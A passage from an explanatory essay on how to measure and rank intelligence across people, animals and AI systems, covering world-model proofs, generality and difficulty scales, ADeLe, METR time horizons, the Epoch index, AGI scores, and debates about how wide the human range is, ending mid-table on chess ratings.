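Richens and colleagues use "contain" in a weaker sense than Dennett would. Their proof shows that someone could work out a model from the agent's behavior, but they say it does not show that the agent uses one to plan. A creature with an enormous collection of excellent habits would contain a model in their sense without ever imagining the result of an action, so Dennett would still class it as Skinnerian.

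Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had made a similar claim in 1970, with much less support. They published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that, under strong assumptions, the theorem proves only that a regulator which keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that does the same thing in every state, and so needs no knowledge of its surroundings, would also qualify.

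The newer proof gives some support to ranking minds by their models. It shows that an agent that can reach many distant goals must have a good model, but an agent with a good model may still be unable to reach any of them, like the person with the Rubik's cube. The proof also gives only an upper limit on the model's error, so if one agent can handle goals of 50 steps and another can handle 100, the first may still have the more accurate model.

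An agent can also leave some things out of its world model. Suppose the temperature in a room and the reading on a thermometer always change together. An agent can reach every goal in that room without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this in a room where people warmed thermometers with their hands. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

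### Good predictions without the underlying law

Astronomy has a famous example of the difference between predicting familiar events and understanding them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found geometric rules that predicted the planets' movements very accurately. Isaac Newton's laws later explained why those rules worked and also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI system that learned to predict orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's laws.

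Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position in 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions were almost perfect even for solar systems it had never seen, with an *R*² (the share of the variation that its predictions accounted for) above 0.9999. On a scale of predictive accuracy in its normal environment, it would rank very close to the top.

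Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A system that had learned the law should need only a few examples. The transformer's predictions were poor after it was trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five different samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect.

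Part of this test was difficult because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so a system that sees only positions has little evidence about the masses in Newton's formula. Vafa and colleagues trained another model directly on the masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered the right law, but it was given information that the transformer had to infer. The difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain the whole failure, because the positions do reveal how far each planet is from the sun, and three of the five formulas ignored distance.

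The board game Othello gave a cleaner test, because the moves played so far completely determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games to predict the next move, and the networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. The researchers then randomly labelled each possible board 0 or 1 and trained the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that bases its predictions on the board should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should usually be able to give different labels to different boards.

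The transformer scored about 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained copy of the same network. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained copy. Training made all four other kinds of network better at treating identical boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. These mistakes suggest that the network had learned only enough about the board to predict legal moves. The same thing happened to the creature that saw pools in two colours. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict moves does just as well if it treats them alike.

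The orbit-predicting transformer is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues because it had only one task, and the proof concerns agents that can reach many different goals. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks which did better on their test of board knowledge were better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging whether black or white had more pieces. Accuracy on a familiar task does not reveal this difference, so a tester has to measure it with questions that the mind was never trained to answer.

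Ranking Kepler and Newton doesn't require choosing weights for those questions, because Newton's laws predict the orbits at least as well as Kepler's rules and also give the forces between planets, the paths of cannonballs and the height of the tides. The transformer is harder to rank because it can predict the positions of planets in a thousand unfamiliar solar systems faster than Newton could have done for one, but a student who has just learned Newton's law can answer questions about gravity that the transformer gets wrong.

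## Scales built on the difficulty of tasks

Whether the transformer or the physics student gets a higher percentage on a test depends on which questions the tester includes. A high jumper's result, by contrast, is the height of the highest bar cleared, regardless of how many easier jumps the athlete made or who else competed. Some researchers try to measure minds in the same way, by ordering tasks from easy to hard and recording how far each mind gets.

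### Capability and generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with a measure of difficulty, *h*, and plot an agent's success rate *ψ*(*h*) at each difficulty. They define the agent's capability as the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 8 and none beyond has a capability of 8. An agent that solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 16 and none beyond has the same capability, even though it can solve some harder tasks and fails at many easy ones.

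Generality measures this difference. Let *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, which is larger when an agent's successes lie further up the scale. The spread is

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/*S*. For the consistent agent, 2*M* and Ψ² are both 64, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. For the inconsistent one, 2*M* is 128, so the spread is 8 and generality is 0.125.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that each get 15 out of 24 items right, an average of 0.625. The items belong to six tasks of four items each. Agent A gets two or three items right in every task. Agent B gets every item right in three tasks, three out of four in another, and none in the last two. A seems more general because its scores vary much less between tasks (a variance of 0.016, against 0.203 for B).

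Difficulty reverses this impression. A does about equally well on easy and hard items, while B is reliable on easy items and fails on hard ones. Suppose that two of the tasks are easy, two medium and two hard, that B gets nothing in the hard ones, and that each level covers one unit of difficulty:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
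| A | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 1.875 | 0.33 | 3.02 |

The two have the same capability, but B is more than four times as general. A's scores looked even until Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sorted the same 24 items into four subject areas and found that A had failed every item in one of them. How even a set of scores looks depends on how the items are grouped, whereas this measure of generality requires only their difficulties.

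The mix of items also affects capability less than it affects an average. If a tester added a hundred hard items and B failed them all, B's average would drop from 0.625 to 0.12, but its capability would stay the same.

If two agents both have infinite generality, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so it dominates the other on these tasks and one number ranks them without any weights. Such minds would fit the linear model perfectly. The less general they are, the less well we can predict from their capabilities which one will solve a particular task.

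### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to several older sets of results. To compare tests with different units, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. An agent scores 0 if difficulty makes no difference to its success, as with agent A, and below 0 if it does better on harder tasks.

In one set of results, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to continue letter series from the C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had capabilities between 11 and 12, but most people were more general than these programs, which solved some difficult arithmetic series and missed simple series that followed other patterns. A program called "repdiff" had a higher capability than one particular person but lower generality, so neither was simply better at letter series. The program is more useful if the next series is known to be arithmetic,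 but the person may be more useful if it is known only to be easy.

An interactive test compared people with Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of expected rewards. The two groups had similar capability, but the program was more general.

Among 496 people who tried to find the best route through mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. About 13% did better on the harder mazes than on the easier ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them used a strategy that suited only certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

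In another experiment, ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Their success declined only slightly as the number of smells grew, and their generality averaged 0.28. The number of smells was a poor guide to which trials a rat would fail, which casts doubt on the idea that the task measures a fixed memory capacity. Researchers often summarise the task by how many correct choices a rat makes in a row before its first mistake, as if its memory worked perfectly until it was full.

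Only a few of the experiments gave different kinds of mind the same test. In one, people, macaques and six artificial neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques, but none of the networks, were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest pictures. But the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty, and the figures were averages over 1,472 people and only five macaques.

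Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The picture experiment supports this. But the rats and the people who solved mazes took different tests, so the difference between 0.28 for the rats and 0.31 for the people is not evidence of which species is more general.

### Who decides what is difficult

A mental task that is hard for one mind may be easy for another, whereas raising a high-jump bar makes the jump harder for everyone. Most people find it much harder to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to tell a cup from a bowl. A pocket calculator can multiply the numbers at once but cannot recognise a cup. On a scale of human difficulty, the calculator solves a hard task and fails an easy one, so it scores low on generality. On a scale of difficulty for calculators, people would score low for the same reason.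 A low score can therefore mean that a mind is erratic, or that the order of difficulty for that mind differs from the one the tester chose.

One way to measure a task's difficulty is to count how many subjects solve it, but this makes every score depend on a population again. For example, if a researcher adds a thousand calculators to the sample, multiplication will count as an easy task.

The alternative is to measure some property of the task itself, such as the number of smells to remember or the amount of distortion in a picture. Difficulty then doesn't depend on the population, but there may be several reasonable properties to choose from. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed that this choice can change which programs rank highest. They compared 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They first treated a flower as difficult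 if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On this measure, a neural network had the highest capability and a type of decision tree had the highest generality. They then measured difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With the same answers from every program, the most capable was now one that used linear discriminant analysis, and the most general was a support vector machine.

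Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that the resources needed to solve a task might provide a universal measure of difficulty. The C-test's letter series give this idea some support, because people generally did better on the series that the test's complexity formula rated easier, although the formula used no human results. But the formula relies on program length, which depends on the reference computer. A brain with large areas devoted to vision is a very different computer from a calculator, and tasks that need few extra resources on one can need many on the other.

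Human working time is another possible measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Minutes have a true zero, so the second figure is meaningfully about 61 times the first. But a task that takes a person 61 times as long need not demand 61 times as much intelligence. Copying a long list takes longer than copying a short one but is no harder to understand. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method, call such a one-dimensional measure "simple (or simplistic)".

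### ADeLe

The rival method rates tasks on many kinds of difficulty at once. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *Nature* 2026) describes this method, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are "volume", which rises with the time a competent person would need, and "atypicality", which rises with how unlikely it is that a question has already appeared in books or on the internet, where a language model could have memorized the answer.

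Zhou and colleagues described every level of each scale, with three sample questions. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where psychologists usually consider 0.7 good. The five raters belonged to the team that developed the method, so outsiders with only the written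 descriptions might agree with GPT-4o less often.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The rule is meant to make levels comparable across scales, so that a 4 for logic is about as demanding as a 4 for chemistry.

Very few questions make demands on only one scale, so to place an AI system on a scale, Zhou and colleagues use the questions at each level on which no other demand is higher. They fit a falling curve to the system's success rates and treat the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability. This gave Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62% of the questions for that scale correctly. Repeating each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times in the test would lower that percentage to below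 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

No other AI system's results affect this figure, but the levels depend on how rare correct answers are among people. ADeLe therefore uses humans as its reference population, which is more stable than a changing population of machines. The models' success rates generally fell as the ratings rose, so human difficulty is at least a rough guide to which tasks are hard for these models. This was not guaranteed, since a fact that only one person in 1,000 knows may be easy for a program trained on the textbook that contains it.

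Anchoring the levels to human success rates will cause problems at higher levels. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, was the best of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. It still answered many level-5 questions correctly, and some of its estimated abilities were above 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10 and beyond. By their rule of thumb, only about eight people alive could answer a question at level 10, and the expected number at level 11 is less than one, so human success rates cannot define levels above that.

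Zhou and colleagues also call these ratio scales, and want to say that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. By the same rule of thumb, a thousandth as many people can answer the level 6 question. As with the two versions of Rasch's model, the data fit either description, so "twice as much" follows from how they chose to number the levels.

### Predicting success on new tasks

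If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to do this for each model, using each question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They scored the predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had got wrong. A program that uses only the model's average gets 0.5 on this measure, because it gives every question the same chance.

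The ADeLe Team report a score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from tasks in the program's training data, and 0.85 on tasks outside it. For o1, the scores are 0.85 and 0.81. In a harder test in the preprint, Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks, and the average over all the models, weighted toward the better ones, was 0.75. A language model trained on the text of the questions reached 0.69, after about 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model it predicted. A program that used only word statistics did no better than chance.

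These are good results for such a small set of numbers, but on the held-back benchmarks the figure for o1 was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. There is therefore less evidence that ADeLe works for the most capable systems, and all the models in the study are now old.

The team reports a profile of 18 abilities for each model because one model can be better than another at some abilities and worse at others. Larger models knew more. Models trained to reason step by step before answering did better at logic, working with quantities and picking out relevant information, even when they were fairly small. They also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this. If a single score were used to compare a large model without this training and a small one with it, the ranking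 would depend on how much weight each ability was given.

A profile also makes it possible to judge a system by the abilities a particular job requires. In an example from the preprint, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its high third ability does not help. Comparing the average ability, 2.25, with the average demand, 1.25, would suggest that it will succeed.

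### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues explained the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It extends Rasch's model by giving each benchmark a slope *a* as well as a difficulty *D*. A system with capability *C* should then get a score of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

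A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a system 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 22 points above should score 90%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results.

This method can compare systems that never took the same test. An old model may have taken only easy benchmarks and a new one only hard benchmarks, because researchers stop using a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks. If models released in between took both kinds, their results show how much harder the new benchmarks are.

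Epoch's index is 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Like W scores, the index has no true zero, so these figures do not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

The ADeLe Team object that each system's place depends on which other systems and benchmarks Epoch includes, and these change every few months. The effect can be small, at least for established models. For example, o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in another. Their other objection, that one dimension hides what each system is good at, is harder to answer. Epoch's formula gives a more capable system a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it treats a system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading pictures as an average system with some large prediction errors.

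### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI against a fixed level of human ability, which the Epoch index lacks. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten categories, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human abilities. Each category counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

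| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

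GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every category and better in most, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. The totals, however, depend on which categories are included and how they are combined. Leaving out sight, hearing, speed and the storage of long-term memories would raise GPT-4 to 40% and GPT-5 to 73%. Multiplying the categories instead of adding them would give both models zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is a sensible aim, but GPT-5's total of 57% still does not measure how much of human intelligence it had.

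The score also gives no credit for ability above the human level. A model that solves problems no mathematician can solve gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult. This limit suits a test for AGI because it prevents a system from making up for a poor memory with superhuman arithmetic. But the score cannot rank two minds that both reach 100%, whereas the Epoch index has no upper limit.

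The categories come from factor analyses of people's test scores. Factor analysis misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree, so the list could omit something that all people can do and a machine cannot.

### General factors in language models

A single number loses less information if AI systems have something like the general factor in human test scores. Researchers disagree about whether they do. In two analyses that Zhou and colleagues contrast in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text), while Ilić found a single general factor. In *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*, a 2025 analysis cited by the ADeLe Team, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two factors and named the second after Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer found that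 one weighted sum explained 90% of the variation, which is closest to Ilić's result.

The ADeLe Team blame the disagreement partly on the changing population of models, since an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, cannot appear as a factor. Suppose no models can plan ahead in the first year, half can in the second, and all can in the third. Planning could appear as a factor only in the second year. Human populations change much more slowly, so the factors psychologists find in them are more stable. The choice of benchmarks also matters, and Burnham's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.

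Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be "jagged", meaning very uneven, though the team also argue that it is inconsistent to believe both. Suppose every model recalls facts far better than people do and counts objects in pictures far worse, and each new model improves at both. Scores on the two tasks will correlate almost perfectly, so one factor will describe the differences between models very well, but every model will still be jagged compared with a person. A strong general factor would therefore support using the Epoch index to rank language models against each other, but not to place people among them.

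### Two scores on the same day

A system's place on any of these scales also depends on the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the information a model has available as it works. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

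Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here. Using the same harness for every model is like giving pigeons and monkeys the same procedure, while using a harness designed for Astra is like making the pigeons peck the sample 20 times. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way, and the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support. Someone who compared Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would mistake a difference in conditions for a difference in ability.

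It is also unclear whether the software that manages context is part of Astra. If it is, in the way that Barton and Barrett count an infant's arms as part of the infant, then 99.9% is Astra's own score. If it is outside help, then a fair comparison with people would require deciding whether they may take notes.

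## How wide the human range is on a larger scale

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems against a well-educated adult, while METR uses the working times of skilled professionals. This choice of reference matters little if all people stand close together on a scale of minds, but if they take up much of the scale, a machine could match some people and still be far below others.

### Yudkowsky's line

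The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people are very close together on a larger scale of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he describes two drawings from his lectures. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life because we deal only with other people. The second is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, in that order, near the left end. The village idiot is right next to Einstein, and the line continues a long way to the right.

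The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. At twelve he had read about "Jupiter Brains", computers the size of a planet, and he pictured minds like that at the right-hand end, though he admits that science fiction is not evidence.

The spacing affects forecasts of AI progress. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. On an evenly spaced line, it might match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's line, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

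### One design, many levels of performance

Yudkowsky's drawing combines several claims. One is that all human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky compares any genetic differences between them to tweaks to an engine. He concludes that their abilities differ very little on a scale that includes other species. He also believes minds far above Einstein are possible.

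Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that they must perform similarly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon. An inventor whose first homemade car reaches two miles an hour can't expect to improve it that quickly, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into the broken rocket car.

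Similar human bodies can also perform very differently. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, despite having the same kind of legs. Grace adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a live one. When a reader objected that a dead brain has no electrical activity, she replied that brains can differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

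Grace argues that harmful mutations could cause large differences between brains of the same design. Each generation adds new mutations and natural selection removes some, until the two processes balance. People would then differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain, so the spread of human ability is a poor guide to how much work engineers would need to get from the village idiot to Einstein. This argument removes one reason for thinking the spread is narrow, but it doesn't show that the spread is wide.

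Yudkowsky's belief in minds much higher than ours doesn't depend on how much people differ. He points out that people have trillions of synapses but need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone who had them continuously for 16 hours a day would have 5,760 a month. This ignores the preparation that insights need, but a mind that had far fewer would still be far ahead of any scientist.

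Alexander mentions a more literal estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. It is hard to know what this would mean, since IQ is only a ranking and nobody comes near that score. Either way, Hofstadter could accept that minds far above Einstein's are possible and still think the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is large.

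### What chess ratings measure

Chess offers a way to check how much people differ, because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, players gain points when they score better than expected and lose points when they score worse. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

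*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player should average a score of 0.5 per game against an opponent with the same rating, 0.24 against one rated 200 points higher, and 0.09 against one rated 400 points higher. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The formula is the same as Rasch's, with an opponent in place of a test question, so the ratings have equal steps but no true zero.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Under the Elo formula, this gap of 2,082 points gives the beginner an expected score of about 1 in 10^(2082/400), or about 1 in 160,000. That is equivalent to one win or two draws in 160,000 games.

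Nobody has played those games, and the figure depends heavily on the rating assumed for a beginner. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts that rating at around 1000, which would change the expected score to about 1 in 51,000. The range is very wide either way. Between a beginner rated 800 and Carlsen, there is room for five successive steps in which the stronger player outscores the weaker by ten to one.

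### How long machines took to pass people

If people are close together on the scale, a steadily improving machine should pass the best of them soon after it passes the worst. AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks. The last column runs to 2020, except for draughts.

| Task | First attempt to human beginner | Beginner to superhuman | Progress after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | at least 14 years |
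| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | over 3 years |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 13 years, to perfect play |
| Image classification | over 14 years | 3 years | over 5 years |

The chess figure starts in 1957 with the first program that could play a complete game. The program's rating was apparently about 800, a number the roboticist Hans Moravec published without giving a source. The figure ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years earlier, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating.

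On these figures, the best program gained about 43 points a year while it was within the human range and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the top rating was 3558. Carlsen's record rating is about three-quarters of the way from the beginner to that program, which fits Hofstadter's picture better than Yudkowsky's. The comparison is rough because people and computers have separate rating lists. Chess ratings also have no known upper limit, so the range above the best human may be much larger than programs have reached so far.

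Go programs improved gradually for decades and took at least 30 years to cross the human range. They were already better than human beginners by 1987. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player and a later version then beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. Go had once seemed to support Yudkowsky, and Alexander had used it that way himself, because progress looked sudden. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

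The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts the crossing with a program that appeared on television in 1956. Part of the evidence that this program could beat a beginner is that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook won the title without ever beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. AI Impacts gives at least 33 years for the crossing, so these doubts don't change the conclusion much.

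AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a contest in which a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained people had an error rate of 5.1%. A program passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another passed the better trained person in 2015 with 4.5%. But seven people are too few to establish a human range. Hardly anyone practises this task seriously, so someone as skilled at it as Magnus Carlsen is at chess might do much better than the trained people did.

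AI Impacts (2020) also reports that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Most of these tasks are games, and years are an imperfect measure of distance because the time taken also depends on how much money and computing power people put in.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace considers whether a more general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their computing power doubles, so without better methods they would need at least 35 doublings to go from beginner to Carlsen. Grace estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points, so about seven doublings would cover the same range. She starts from a correlation of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence, and assumes that the pattern seen across ordinary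 size differences of around 10% would hold for a brain twice as large. She calls the correlations behind the estimate problematic but suggestive.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's evidence convincing, and looked for a way to reconcile them. He began with Grace's explanation that mutations make people differ. He accepted that they might, but didn't see why those differences should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

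Another possibility is that brains evolved for other things and are bad at chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a few operations per second. Most people may play chess in a similarly indirect way, while masters use more of the brain's power. This would explain why the worst players are hardly better than choosing moves at random, and how a few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

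But people should then differ much less at tasks that suit their brains, such as recognising objects and moving around them. Driving consists largely of such tasks, yet in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Alexander also considered whether machines might average out at a human level by being far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reactions than a person but may not be able to handle ice. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people still evaluated some chess positions better than computers did. He was puzzled about why the average would fall inside the human range so often. A reader suggested in the comments that people hold contests with machines only when both sides have a chance, so nobody arranges one in compiling spreadsheets or charming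 voters. This could explain why so many famous cases involve a long period of close competition, though it doesn't explain why beginners and champions are so far apart in chess.

Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is vast. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a constant pace, a project that took five years to reach 20 would need another 45 years to reach 200, and would spend most of that time within the human range. He compares this to whales, which differ more from each other in absolute size than an elephant differs from a bacterium.

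Alexander found some support in brain sizes. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The smallest and largest human brains therefore differed by nearly as much as the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. He recognises that this is weak evidence, since brain size is a poor guide to differences in ability between people. If the range is vast, the slow progress of chess programs makes sense. But evolution would also have produced an enormous increase in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to scale up once the right design exists.

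### Reasoning and perception

The human range may also be wide for some abilities and narrow for others. Einstein and the village idiot both learned to speak without lessons, and both could recognise a cup and guess what other people wanted. They differed far more in deliberate reasoning, which requires holding on to a problem and working through many steps. Someone who does this all day, using methods developed by others over centuries, may do more of it in a week than another person does in years. The two might be close together on a scale of perception, as in Yudkowsky's drawing, while a scale of reasoning might look more like Hofstadter's.

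The three years for image classification and the decades for board games fit this idea, although self-driving cars fit it less well. There is also evidence that people differ greatly in intellectual work. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Since entrants are usually good at mathematics, people in general must differ even more.

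These numbers are an imperfect guide to differences in ability. A chimpanzee would score zero in the Putnam competition, but it would not be equal in ability to the students who also scored zero. The productivity figures may exaggerate differences in ability, because small advantages multiply. If research has six stages and one scientist is 1.5 times as effective as another at each, the first will produce 1.5⁶, or about 11 times, as much. The IQ-test designer David Wechsler argued in 1935 that on measures with a true zero, the best of a thousand people usually does only two or three times as well as the worst. This is compatible with a tenfold difference in published research, so the width of the human range depends on whether one measures the component abilities or the finished work.

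### The distance depends on the unit

Yudkowsky's unit is "brain-design-distance", and AI Impacts uses a similar one when it asks how much effort engineers would need to build a machine at each level. Neither has a way to put numbers on its unit. The village idiot and Einstein could be very close in design even if their performance is far apart, just as a rocket car with a broken fuel tank is close in design to one that works, so Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right.

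The choice of unit matters even within chess. This table compares three players, using the Elo formula to predict their results against the weakest and the strongest of them:

| Player | Rating | Expected score against the beginner | Expected score against the champion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 800 | 50% | 0.0006% |
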